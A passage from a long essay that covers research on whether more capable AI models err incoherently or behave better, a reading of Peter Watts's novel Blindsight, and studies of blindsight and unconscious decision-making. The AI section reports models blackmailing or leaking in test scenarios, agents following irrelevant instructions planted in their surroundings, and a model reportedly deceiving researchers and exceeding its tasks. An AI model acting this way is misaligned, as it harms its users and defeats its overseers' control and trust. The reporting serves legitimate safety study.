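Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge exams, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because when the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

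In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so their knowledge of what to aim for improved faster than their ability to get there reliably.

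The results don't show that high intelligence always makes behaviour incoherent. If it did, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be hard to build, and might even be physically impossible. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a model's squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance falls from 4 to 1, its incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but it is a much better model. Errors can also be made more or less consistent. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as the theory predicts, though an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

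Exam results are also limited evidence about a model's goals, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry has a misconception rather than the wrong aim. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks specified the intended goal well. They worry that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate as the model improves. Their experiments did not include this case, which matters most for step 4 of the risk argument.

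Their findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still be erratic when it has to bring one about. Choosing between two outcomes takes one word, while fixing a program can take hundreds of steps, each of which may go wrong.

### Whether abler models behave better

Comparisons of models from different developers show no dependable link between ability and good conduct. Such a link would bear on how likely a superintelligence is to have good goals. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios that tempted them to do either. Across 21 models, the correlation between general knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. With another 19 models included, the correlation shrank to −0.16,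 and among the new models alone it was +0.07. These estimates are very uncertain. Individual models differed more clearly, with Mistral-Large blackmailing or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

*No More, No Less* (2026) compares how well AI agents complete programming tasks with how well they stick to them. The second test rewards an agent for using relevant hints in its surroundings and ignoring instructions that have nothing to do with its job:

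| Model | Tasks completed | Task alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 72% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 was the best at using hints, but it also carried out many of the irrelevant instructions. So two models of almost equal ability behaved very differently.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) found a stronger connection, with ability explaining 43% to 50% of the variation in how well 14 models identified the task they were supposed to do. But working out what someone wants is itself a skill, so some connection is almost inevitable, and an agent can be excellent at it without caring what that person wants.

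*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which scored 24 models, suggests that models from major laboratories probably do better because those laboratories invest more in alignment training. The same laboratories also tend to build the most capable models, so ability and good conduct could rise together even if neither caused the other.

Comparing models from one developer removes some of this problem. AI companies publish system cards, which report what a new model can do and how it behaved in tests. In several comparisons from the AI company Anthropic's cards, the more capable models have so far also behaved better. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over its predecessor on many ability tests. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of that card, the company also called it its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. Anthropic found that the later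 Sonnet 5 behaved better than Sonnet 4.6, but not as well as the more capable Opus and Mythos models.

Later system cards break the pattern. The card for *Claude Fable 5* rates its underlying model, Mythos 5, slightly behind Mythos Preview. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the Fable 5.1 system card, calls Fable 5.1 the most capable public model at its release, by a healthy margin. Anthropic judged its underlying model slightly worse behaved than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to go along with misuse, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task.

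An optimist can attribute the general improvement in conduct to greater ability, since a model that understands people better is more likely to do what they mean. But Anthropic kept improving its alignment training over the same period, which could explain the trend instead. System cards cannot show which explanation is right. Better conduct also does not necessarily mean less danger. The summary of the Mythos Preview card quotes Anthropic as saying that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had made to date, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

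OpenAI had a clearer failure in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to work much better without human help than GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

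This is one model, and neither lying in a test nor praising tyrants reveals a final goal. But the case shows that a leading developer that wanted a well-behaved model could make a very capable one that fell short of the developer's own standard. It also reveals a bias in the other evidence, because companies release the models that pass their tests and hold back some that fail. Comparing released models will therefore tend to make ability and good conduct look more closely connected than they are.

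## How Blindsight shows intelligence without consciousness

In *Blindsight*, Watts presents intelligence without experience mainly through a few scenes, several of which depend on surprises. This section gives away the ending, so some readers may prefer to read the novel first.

In 2082, tens of thousands of alien probes burn up over Earth in a neat grid, apparently after surveying the planet. A ship called Theseus goes to look for whoever sent them. Half a light year from home, it finds Rorschach, a city-sized tangle of spines that is still growing, in orbit around a dark body ten times as massive as Jupiter. The main characters are:

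- Siri Keeton, the narrator, who reports to Earth on what the others are doing
- Susan James, a linguist who shares her brain with three other personalities, including the abrasive Sascha
- Amanda Bates, a soldier who commands a squad of robots
- Isaac Szpindel, a biologist, and Robert Cunningham, who replaces him when he dies
- Jukka Sarasti, the commander, who is a vampire (in the novel, vampires are an extinct subspecies of human that ate other humans, and geneticists have brought them back)
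- the Captain, the ship's computer, which gives its orders through Sarasti

### Talking to Rorschach

Rorschach greets the ship by name, in English and in a human voice, and warns it to stay away. James works out that Rorschach learned human languages by listening to several years of radio traffic between ships. At first she is impressed, because its grammar seems too complex for mere repetition, and she tells Sarasti that the speakers are "not parrots" and "know the rules" of the language.

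But hours of conversation with Rorschach produce almost no information. When James asks which environments it considers lethal, it replies that "there are many migrating circumstances". She had hoped a question about danger would change how quickly it answered, as fear might in a person, but it doesn't. She suggests that Rorschach may process language in smaller units than people do, which would make it quick but inconsistent. Szpindel says a human who talked like this might be a clinical sociopath.

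James's personalities then start sending deliberately confusing messages. Sascha says that their cousins "lie about the family tree" and that "we do not like annoying cousins". The first phrase could mean telling falsehoods about one's ancestry or lounging near a tree. The second could mean disliking cousins who annoy people or disliking the act of annoying cousins. Rorschach replies that it would like to know about this tree. Bates takes this as a request for clarification, but Sascha says it is only a follow-up question. Later she says that their nephews are "hard as Hobblinites", a word she has made up. Rorschach remarks that she hasn't mentioned her father. Sascha answers with a crude sexual insult, cuts the connection and tells the astonished crew that Rorschach has no idea what either of them is saying.

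The made-up word is better evidence for this than the ambiguous phrases. People settle most ambiguities without noticing them, but they would probably ask what a Hobblinite was. But Rorschach has been dodging questions all along and may not want to clear anything up. Sascha's insult is hardly a test, because she has already made up her mind when she sends it. Rorschach shows no sign of offence when it next makes contact, but a patient diplomat might also ignore an insult.

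James is more careful than Sascha, concluding that matching patterns is not comprehension but that Rorschach could still be intelligent. The scene therefore separates competence from understanding, but does not yet show anything about whether Rorschach has experiences.

### The Chinese Room

Szpindel compares Rorschach to a Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980 to argue that a computer could not understand a language merely by running the right program. In a flashback, Siri explains it to Chelsea, his girlfriend at the time. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room, and sheets of squiggles come in through a slot. He follows a set of rules to put together a response from a huge database of squiggles, then pushes it back out. If the rules are good enough, people outside will think they are talking to someone who speaks Chinese, yet the man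 has no idea what either side is saying.

Siri calls the argument a fallacy. He says the man is only one component and the whole room understands Chinese, just as a brain can understand English although no single neuron does. Philosophers call this the systems reply. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the man would then contain a second system that understood Chinese even though he did not.

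If the systems reply is right, the crew may have drawn the wrong conclusion. Rorschach might understand what it says even if no part of it does, and a few odd replies would show only that its rules were incomplete. The thought experiment is also about understanding rather than consciousness. Someone could accept that the room understands Chinese and still doubt that it feels anything, so even if Rorschach doesn't understand, the crew would need a further argument to show that it isn't conscious.

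Watts complicates matters when the crew sends a probe towards Rorschach. Sarasti orders everyone to ignore its messages, which change from polite warnings to swearing and threats. Then Rorschach seems to realise why nobody is answering. It says some "high-priced consultant" has told the crew not to worry, and that they must think nobody is there. "You think we're nothing but a Chinese Room," it sneers. "Your mistake, Theseus."

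The taunt is impressive because Rorschach has worked out what the crew believes from how they behave. But by Watts's own account, tracking what others intend takes no self-awareness. The words alone prove little, because a good enough set of rules could also produce a denial of following rules. The crew is mistaken, though, at least in starting to treat Rorschach as less of a threat because it may not understand them, since it goes on to outmanoeuvre them.

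### What the captive scramblers can do

The crew raids Rorschach and captures two of the creatures inside, called scramblers. Each has nine jointed arms but no brain, and apparently no genes. Cunningham compares Rorschach to bees and the scramblers to honeycomb, because Rorschach seems to make them and keep them alive with its magnetic fields. He thinks they normally work as parts of a network, so they may not be separate minds.

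The captive scramblers seem to do nothing in their cages until James notices one signaling the other by tapping on the wall. The exchange takes about half a second, and she has to slow it down to nearly a minute to hear the pattern. Cunningham says that honeybees communicate too. James replies that honeybees don't hide what they are saying from an observer.

Siri has already suggested hurting the captive scramblers, "if they're not sentient anyway". On Sarasti's orders, James designs a way to do it. She shows one scrambler a shape and gives the other a menu of shapes, then heats them with microwaves until the second picks the shape the first has seen. The first has to tell the second the answer to stop the pain, and James hopes to decode their language by recording how they communicate.

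The scramblers' tests start with yellow squares, and six and a half minutes later they can tell apart two shifting 26-faced solids that differ by one face in a single frame. Within ten minutes of James teaching them that one plus one is two, they produce ten-digit prime numbers on demand. They also continue a series of drawings freehand and end it with a figure that leads back to the beginning, but James still can't understand anything they say to each other.

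James, horrified that she is torturing the aliens, says, "They're smarter than us." Cunningham points out that millions of computer programs do this kind of calculation "without ever waking up". Both could be right, because James is talking about ability and Cunningham about experience. He also suggests that the aliens' skill at the puzzles may be a narrow gift, like that of a savant who can calculate dates but not manage daily life.

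Cunningham later finds better evidence of broad intelligence. People's eyes make tiny jumps, and the brain ignores what the eyes take in during them. A scrambler the crew met earlier had hidden from them by moving only during these jumps. Cunningham argues that it could not have inherited the trick, because its ancestors had presumably never met a mammal, so it must have detected the crew's nerve signals and invented the method on the spot. The method failed when several people were watching, but improvising it took intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

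James compares the scramblers to people with blindsight, the condition that gives the novel its title. Blindsight usually follows damage to the visual part of the brain, and people who have it can respond to things they say they can't see. She suggests that scramblers are like this with every sense. They know the answers, but it is "almost as though they don't know they know". She calls this only a metaphor, and the puzzle tests don't rule out that the scramblers are conscious.

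### Sarasti's case against consciousness

To convince Siri, Sarasti first has the scramblers repeat their puzzles while he adds oxygen, which is poisonous to them, to their cages. Their performance does not change. He then attacks Siri, slashing his hand, and while the pain distracts Siri, something burns his back. "So much more aware, so much less perceptive," Sarasti says. "An automaton could do better." He says Siri became so obsessed with one threat that he missed the other.

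This demonstration is vivid, but it would make a poor experiment because the scramblers already knew the puzzles and the penalty for failing, whereas the attack took Siri by surprise. A conscious creature can also keep working through pain if stopping would make it worse.

The speech that follows is more of an argument. Siri warns that he can report only what he heard, not what Sarasti said. Its main steps are these:

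1. People credit consciousness with their choices, insights and skills, but the brain does the real work without it. The body begins to move before a person is aware of deciding to move, solutions arrive during sleep, and pianists play worse when they think about their fingers.
2. People may learn these skills consciously, but that doesn't prove there is no other way to learn them. Machines learn to play chess and drive cars without being conscious.
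3. Consciousness uses time and energy. When a lion attacks, the faster, unconscious parts of the brain have to react before the conscious self gets in the way.
4. Therefore a mind without consciousness could do everything a human mind can, and do it better.
5. The scramblers are such minds.

The second step only partly answers an obvious objection to the first, because it shows that some skills don't require conscious learning, while the conclusion is about all skills. The last step assumes that the scramblers are not conscious, which is what Sarasti needs to show.

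Sarasti also explains how consciousness could have evolved despite being useless. In his account, brains developed rewards for useful activities, then began to get those rewards without doing anything useful, which led to music and art. They began to model themselves, then to model the process of modelling. He calls the resulting "I" a parasite. Cunningham similarly suggests that the brain's picture of itself might be a mistake, like the output of a cosmic ray detector pointed at its own circuits. The detector would represent the circuits in terms of cosmic rays because it can't represent anything else.

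Watts's treatment of the self owes a good deal to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In the endnotes, Watts says that Metzinger's *Being No One* (2003) explains both the sense of self and why certain thinking systems would produce an illusory first-person narrator, though he hasn't read the whole book and has no idea whether Metzinger is right. Even if the self is an illusion, it doesn't follow that nobody has experiences. Siri's pain may still hurt even if no inner "I" feels it. Sarasti moves easily between the two claims in his speech, partly because Watts uses "self-awareness" and "sentience" for both having a self and having experiences.

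### Whether Watts believes it

James objects that natural selection would have eliminated consciousness if it were so harmful. Sarasti replies that evolution produces designs that beat the available alternatives, not the best possible design. He compares humans to flightless birds on a remote island, which seem successful only because they have never met a serious competitor.

Watts makes the same argument in the endnotes. Most people assume that consciousness must be worth having, or natural selection would have weeded it out. Watts writes that they are "probably right" and adds, "I hope they are." He calls the novel a game of "Just suppose" and "What if". But he points out that dodos could have used the same reasoning a thousand years ago to prove their own superiority. The dodo example shows that surviving so far doesn't prove a species has the best design, though it doesn't show that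 consciousness is a flaw in ours.

In 2006, Watts was exploring a premise that he hoped was false. In the acknowledgments to *Blindsight*, he thanks the novelist Karl Schroeder for conversations about sentience and intelligence, and describes parts of the book as a reply to arguments in Schroeder's novel *Permanence*. He says he disagrees with Schroeder's reasoning at almost every step, and is still trying to work out how they reached the same general conclusion.

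### How talking becomes an attack

If scramblers aren't conscious, human conversation might look very strange to them. Sascha tries to explain this to Siri by telling him to imagine that he is a scrambler, with "intellect but no insight, agendas but no awareness". The scrambler picks up a human broadcast and reasons roughly as follows:

1. The signal has too much structure to have arisen by chance, so something intelligent must have sent it.
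2. Messages from relatives or allies contain useful information. Messages from enemies may also be useful, since they can reveal what the enemy is doing.
3. This signal includes remarks about enjoying someone's company, appreciating a work of art and being hated for one's freedom. None of them translates into anything useful.
4. The sender has therefore disguised nonsense as a message, so that anyone who decodes it wastes time and energy.
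5. Relatives and allies would not do that. The signal works like a virus, so it is an attack.

Suppose decoding any message takes one unit of energy. A warning about a predator might save the listener a hundred units, but a remark about a poem saves nothing, so the listener loses one unit. If Earth sends out millions of such remarks, a listener who decodes them all loses millions of units.

Sascha concludes that humans attacked first, long before the probes arrived. Siri realises that the scramblers need not hate anyone, and that even saying "we come in peace" would be an act of war. James, who has built her life on the belief that communication resolves conflict, can hardly bear this idea. She reminds Siri that it is true only if Sarasti is right.

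The third step is doubtful even if he is. What people say about their feelings helps predict what they will do. Someone who says they enjoyed a meal will probably go back to the restaurant. A scrambler that can predict when a person's eyes will move should be able to learn what people do after saying they like something, without liking anything itself.

The fourth step is even weaker, because a signal can be useless to a listener without being meant to harm it. Birdsong is useless to deer, but it isn't an attack on them. Humans were broadcasting to each other, and Rorschach had learned their languages from such broadcasts, so it had good reason to suspect that the messages were not meant for it.

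The conclusion makes more sense as a precaution. A cautious creature may treat every suspicious signal as an attack if ignoring a real one could be fatal and destroying a harmless stranger would do it little harm. The crew reasons similarly about its prisoners. Sarasti refuses to release them because of what they might do if they were stronger, rather than anything they have done. Lack of consciousness may make the misunderstanding more likely, but it isn't necessary for the violence.

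### The scrambler that left itself out

After this conversation, Siri remembers a mistake by one of the captive scramblers. James had shown it pictures of a pyramid, a star, a scrambler and Rorschach, and asked it to name the objects in the window. It replied, "Polyhedron star Rorschach are present," leaving out the scrambler. The wrong answer automatically set off the microwaves, and the captive answered correctly the second time. James thought it was a stupid mistake for something so clever, and assumed it happened because the captives were dying.

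Siri now thinks the scrambler's answer wasn't a mistake. James meant to ask what the scrambler could see, but it interpreted her question as asking what it was aware of, and it was not aware of itself. This convinces Siri that Sarasti is right.

However, if the scrambler was not aware of anything, an honest answer to that question would have been an empty list. It named three of the four pictures, so Siri's interpretation suggests at most that it lacked self-awareness, not that it felt nothing. Its correct second answer also shows that it could identify the picture of a scrambler when it had to.

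The scene works well as a clue in the story, but a single wrong answer from a dying, captive scrambler is weak scientific evidence. James could have repeated the test with pictures of other creatures, or of the scrambler's cellmate, to see whether it omitted only itself.

### Siri, the translator who does not understand

Siri is the human character who most resembles the aliens. When he was a child, surgeons removed half his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he felt he had lost his empathy. In the first scene, other boys are beating up his best friend, Pag, and Siri doesn't especially want to help. He intervenes only because he remembers stories that praise people who stand up for the underdog. One of the boys calls Siri a zombie. Pag tells him the real Siri died, and that he is "some whole other kid" who grew out of what was left.

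He learns to get along with people by watching them, working out the rules they follow and copying them. This leads to his job as a synthesist, explaining the work of brilliant specialists to people who could never follow it. He doesn't understand the work either. He reads the specialists' faces, pauses and movements, and turns what he finds into reports. "I knew all about Chinese Rooms," he says. "I was one." Cunningham describes the job more harshly, as "processing without comprehension".

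Siri even has something like blindsight, solving a hard problem without knowing it. He sees what he takes to be hallucinations of bony, many-armed creatures before anyone has met a scrambler. Cunningham later suggests that unconscious parts of Siri's brain had worked out from Rorschach's structure what its inhabitants would look like, and that this could reach him only as images.

But he plainly has feelings. When Chelsea is dying of an engineered disease that turns her muscles to bone, she calls to say goodbye. He searches millions of records of deathbed conversations for the right words but never answers. "I just couldn't find an algorithm that fit," he says. He says he wanted to talk to her more than anything, though his silence made him seem not to care. It shows how badly someone can misjudge another mind by what it says or fails to say, which is a warning about the crew's method with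 Rorschach.

Siri's own method also fails him. He becomes sure that Bates is planning a mutiny, but Sarasti says that she isn't and that Siri has been reading his own opinions into other people. Sarasti compares him to a laser that searches a room for darkness and finds light wherever it points. By the end, Siri has become less detached. This suits Sarasti, who needs a messenger that can persuade people on Earth. A drone could carry the data, he says, but "it can't *convince* anyone". Sarasti argues that consciousness is useless, yet he relies on a frightened, suffering man to make the case. This gives consciousness a use, though it doesn't quite contradict his argument, because the audience is human.

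### The commander, the vampires and the last doubt

In the final battle, someone tampers with the drugs that stop Sarasti from having seizures at the sight of right angles, a weakness all vampires share. He has a seizure, and a robot drives a spike into his skull. His corpse then grabs Siri and pushes him towards an escape shuttle, while the Captain types messages with one of the corpse's hands.

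Siri asks whether Sarasti ever decided anything for himself, or whether the crew had been following the computer all along. The Captain replies that people dislike orders from machines and are happier this way, which doesn't fully answer the question. Siri later describes the two as a hybrid intelligence, so Sarasti may have been a partner or only a mouthpiece. Either way, a machine may have been behind the speech against consciousness. Watts doesn't say whether the Captain is conscious.

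The arrangement resembles Sarasti's view that unconscious processes make the decisions and the conscious self takes the credit. Siri suspects that the Captain heard the scramblers tapping before James did and turned up the sound so she would think she had discovered it. Bates's robots would fight better if they didn't have to wait for her approval. She is there partly because a commander who will be the enemy's first target is less likely to start a needless war.

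Theseus destroys itself, and apparently Rorschach too. Siri spends decades falling back towards Earth, mostly asleep. A message from his father seems to warn him to stay away. On the radio, he hears less and less ordinary talk and no music, only traffic control, occasional chases and eerie clicking. He concludes that the vampires have taken over. He thinks they were less conscious than humans, and were losing what consciousness they had when their problem with right angles wiped them out around the dawn of civilisation.

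The missing music fits the endnotes, where Watts suggests that art may be an exception because it seems to need some self-awareness. But Siri is guessing from a few broadcasts, and an uprising by fully conscious vampires might sound the same. He had also been wrong before, when he thought he saw a mutiny. Bates had earlier considered whether people could compete with the scramblers by giving up consciousness. She doubted that it would count as winning, and asked what the difference was between being dead and "just not knowing you're alive."

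Siri thinks he may be the last conscious being in the universe by the time he gets home, then wonders whether he is "even that much". Cunningham said a clever automaton could write letters home and imitate human feelings without being aware that it existed. Siri's narrative could be such a letter. He says he treasures every word of his father's message, but an automaton that had learned what sons say would write the same thing. Readers know Siri only through his words, just as the crew first knew Rorschach.

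## Does competence need consciousness? Evidence from people and machines

Sarasti's speech against consciousness and Watts's endnotes mix evidence for three claims of very different strength:

- Some skilled acts need no consciousness. People can do certain difficult things without experiencing what guides them.
- General intelligence needs no consciousness. A mind could predict, plan and solve unfamiliar problems at least as well as a person without experiencing anything.
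- Consciousness is a net cost. A mind that has experiences does worse overall than it would without them.

The scramblers could exist only if general intelligence needs no consciousness, and Sarasti expects them to beat humans because he thinks consciousness does more harm than good. But most of the research Watts cites is about particular skills. A typist who pays no attention to her fingers shows that typing needs little awareness, though she probably still has to think about what to write.

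### What people with blindsight can do

Blindsight is the best-known evidence that people can perceive things without consciousness. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz recalled in *Looking back* (2010) that he came up with the word in 1973, when Oxford's neurology department asked him for the title of a talk about a patient called DB. Surgeons had removed DB's right visual cortex, which handles the left half of the scene, so he was blind to everything on his left. Yet an eye surgeon noticed that DB could find an outstretched hand there more accurately than one would expect.

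Monkeys had already shown something similar. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Nicholas Humphrey describes playing with Helen, a monkey who had seemed completely blind since Weiskrantz removed her primary visual cortex. Within a week of starting to play with him, she was reaching to touch a small flashing light. Seven years later, she could run around an arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts.

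A monkey can't say what it sees, so experimenters make it choose between alternatives. Weiskrantz used this forced-choice method with DB. An experimenter might show an X or an O on his blind side, and DB had to name one even though he said he saw nothing. He scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, which surprised him as much as the experimenters. He was also good at pointing to where a light had flashed, but less good at moving his eyes there.

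Three decades later, Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to ‘sighted-sight’?*, tested DB with a small, faint pattern of stripes. It appeared in one of two time intervals, and he had to say which:

| Test | Correct on the blind side | Correct on the sighted side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% contrast, each side tested separately | 87% | 50% |
| 7% contrast, sides mixed at random | 84% | 56% |
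| 8% contrast, each side tested separately | 92% | 60% |

Six people of about DB's age with normal vision averaged 57% on the 7% pattern, lower than DB's score on his blind side.

DB's reports of awareness complicate this evidence for Sarasti. When the experimenters tested each side separately, he reported some awareness of 80% of the patterns on his blind side. He said it felt like a finger pointing through the screen, not at all like seeing. He reported no awareness of the patterns on his sighted side, where he was guessing. In that test, the side with more awareness did better. When the experimenters mixed the two sides, his awareness on the blind side disappeared but his accuracy hardly changed. That is good evidence that his accuracy did not depend on the awareness he reported, although it comes from only 30 trials on each side in one test and 50 in the other. The blind side's advantage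 was also limited to faint patterns of a certain kind. According to Scientific American, people with blindsight can't make out fine details or complex movements on their blind side.

Researchers have studied another patient, GY, even more closely. He lost almost all of the visual cortex on the left side of his brain in a road accident when he was eight. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes an experiment in which GY used one pair of keys to report which way a spot had moved and another to report whether he had experienced it at all. When the experimenters reduced the contrast, he reported awareness much less often but still usually got the direction right.

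Sceptics suggested that light might stray from the blind side into the sighted side. Weiskrantz answers that patients can't detect a light that falls on the eye's natural blind spot, where there are no receptors, but can detect the same light in the blind area around it. Some patients may have small islands of working visual cortex, but tests of GY found none outside the part that serves the centre of his vision, which the accident had spared. Only a minority of patients with damage to the visual cortex have shown blindsight, however.

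### Unseen, or seen badly?

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that people with blindsight are conscious of what they detect. On his account, their experience is so poor and strange that they are reluctant to call it seeing.

He relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can detect something from how willing they are to say so. Suppose a patient's visual system produces a signal that averages 2 when the screen is blank and 4 when a light flashes, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The patient's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages in standard deviations:

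d′ = (4 − 2) / 1 = 2

Suppose the patient says "I saw something" only if the signal is above 6. A flash produces a signal that strong only about 2% of the time, so the patient nearly always denies seeing it. But if the experimenter asks which of two intervals contained the flash, the patient can pick the one with the stronger signal and be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), or about 92%. A single weak signal, which might be conscious, explains both the denials and the good guesses.

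If patients are merely cautious, changing the question should change what they report. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth showed GY bright spots and told him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly ever pressed it, except for spots near the centre of his vision. When they told him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of his blind side. Another patient, EY, seemed almost completely blind on one side when asked about seeing, but not when asked about awareness.

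Other studies suggest that some patients have more experience than they first admit. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR, but concluded from a further experiment that her guesses did not come from unconscious vision. Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, describe a patient who was accurate only when she reported some awareness on a graded scale. When 12 patients practised guessing every day for three months, they became more accurate and generally reported more awareness.

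Phillips also has to explain why GY reported awareness much more often on his sighted side than on his blind side, even when he performed equally well on both. In a 2011 experiment, researchers weakened the stimuli on GY's sighted side until his accuracy there matched his accuracy on his blind side. He reported awareness of 43% of the stimuli on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side. Phillips replies that equal performance need not mean equal experience. For example, a colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lamp, and someone who can't recognise shapes can tell from its colour, even though the light looks different to them.

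### The reply from Michel and Lau

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that people with blindsight are aware of some things on their blind side, but deny that this awareness explains what the patients can do. A vague feeling that something has appeared doesn't tell a patient whether it was a horizontal or vertical line, yet patients sometimes answer such questions correctly more than 90% of the time. GY's answers to the question about awareness may show only that he knew when something was there, perhaps because he noticed his own eye movements.

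Michel and Lau also doubt that GY was merely being cautious. In the 2011 experiment he could bet on his answers, and he bet as readily on answers about his blind side as on those about his sighted side. But on the blind side, his bets were less closely related to whether each answer was right. He seems to have known that he was doing well in general without being able to tell which answers were right.

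Another disagreement is about what a strict threshold for reporting is. Phillips thinks it concerns how the patient responds. Michel and Lau suggest that there may also be a perceptual threshold, which a signal has to cross before it produces any experience at all. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people don't constantly have faint hallucinations of elephants. If brain damage makes the perceptual threshold too strict, a patient could have a useful signal and no experience of it. Phillips objects that a theory with one threshold is simpler than a theory with two. Michel and Lau answer with independent evidence, such as an experiment in which altering activity in the visual cortex of mice changed how readily the mice responded but had little effect on their sensitivity.

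The most technical evidence comes from Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*. They estimated a patient's sensitivity without letting his caution affect the result. If caution alone explained his blindsight, his sensitivity should have been the same whether he had to say if a stimulus was present or choose which of two intervals contained it. For stationary stimuli, it was higher when he had to choose, which was not true of people with normal vision. Phillips replies that the patient's threshold for saying yes may have varied from trial to trial. This would make his yes-or-no answers look less sensitive than they were, but it would not affect his choices between intervals, because choosing the stronger of two signals needs no threshold. Michel and Lau ask why the threshold would vary for stationary stimuli but not, as a later study found, for moving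 ones. They suggest that patients do not experience stationary stimuli, and that experiencing them would help keep the threshold steady.

Phillips has shown that a patient's denial of seeing is weak evidence that the patient experienced nothing. But Michel and Lau's point about specific features is still hard to answer, because a faint conscious impression would have to contain the direction of the line or the shape of the letter to explain the patient's success. Unconscious perception therefore remains a strong possibility for some skilled tasks, though blindsight doesn't prove it.

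Even if it did, DB was conscious in every other respect. He understood the instructions, agreed to guess about things he thought he couldn't see, and found the trials on his sighted side tiring. James compares scramblers to people with blindsight in all their senses, but her comparison leaves out the conscious person who put the unconscious information to use. No patient has been in that position, so the research can't show how well such a creature would manage.

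### Better decisions without thinking?

Watts writes that "very timely experimental support" for the novel's premise appeared while an editor was checking the manuscript. He is referring to a 2006 paper in *Science* by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, which he summarises as showing that the unconscious mind is better at making complex decisions than the conscious mind.

In the main experiment, participants read about four imaginary cars. Some read four facts about each car, such as its fuel economy, and others read twelve. One car had mostly good features, one had mostly bad ones, and the other two were in between. Half of the participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while the rest solved anagrams. Among participants given four facts about each car, those who thought about the cars were slightly better at choosing the best one. Among those given twelve, about 60% of the people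 who solved anagrams chose the best car, compared with about a quarter of those who thought about the choice. Dijksterhuis and colleagues concluded that people keep weighing complicated options unconsciously while they attend to something else.

The result has not held up well. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated this kind of experiment with 399 participants, about ten times as many as in a typical earlier study. They chose the conditions that supporters of the idea considered most favourable, and found no advantage for distracted people. They also did a meta-analysis of earlier experiments and found that the reported advantages came from small studies. Small studies give more erratic results, and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones.

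Even if the effect had been real, the experiment would have been weak support for the novel, because everyone in it read the facts about the cars consciously and the anagrams group did a conscious task while they waited. It would have shown only that conscious people sometimes benefit from a break.

### Does the body move first?

Sarasti says that the body begins to act before a person is aware of deciding. Watts's source is the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. In Libet's experiments of the early 1980s, people watched a dot circling a clock face and flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. But electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, starting about 550 milliseconds before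 the movement. The brain seemed to have begun the action about a third of a second before the person knew about it.

Watts adds "but see" and cites two articles that complicate the claim. In one, Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer (1999) found that the readiness potential did not start earlier when people reported an earlier urge. If the readiness potential caused the urge, it should have started earlier too.

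In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012), Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation of the build-up itself. Brain activity drifts up and down at random. They proposed that when people have no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another, they move when this drifting activity happens to cross a threshold. In their model, the activity x changes over a short time Δt roughly as follows:

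change in x = (I − kx) × Δt + random noise

I is a steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls the activity back down, and the noise usually determines when the activity crosses the threshold.

Libet lined up many recordings of brain activity at the moment of movement and averaged the activity that came before it, which would make random drift look like a gradual build-up. Similarly, if someone measured the height of the sea just before each wave that splashed over a harbour wall, the average would show the water rising, but that wouldn't mean a splash was already certain when the rise began. Schurger and colleagues also interrupted people with clicks at unpredictable times and asked them to move as fast as they could. The fastest responses came when activity had already been drifting in the right direction before the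 click. That drift could not have been preparation for the click, since nobody knew when it would come.

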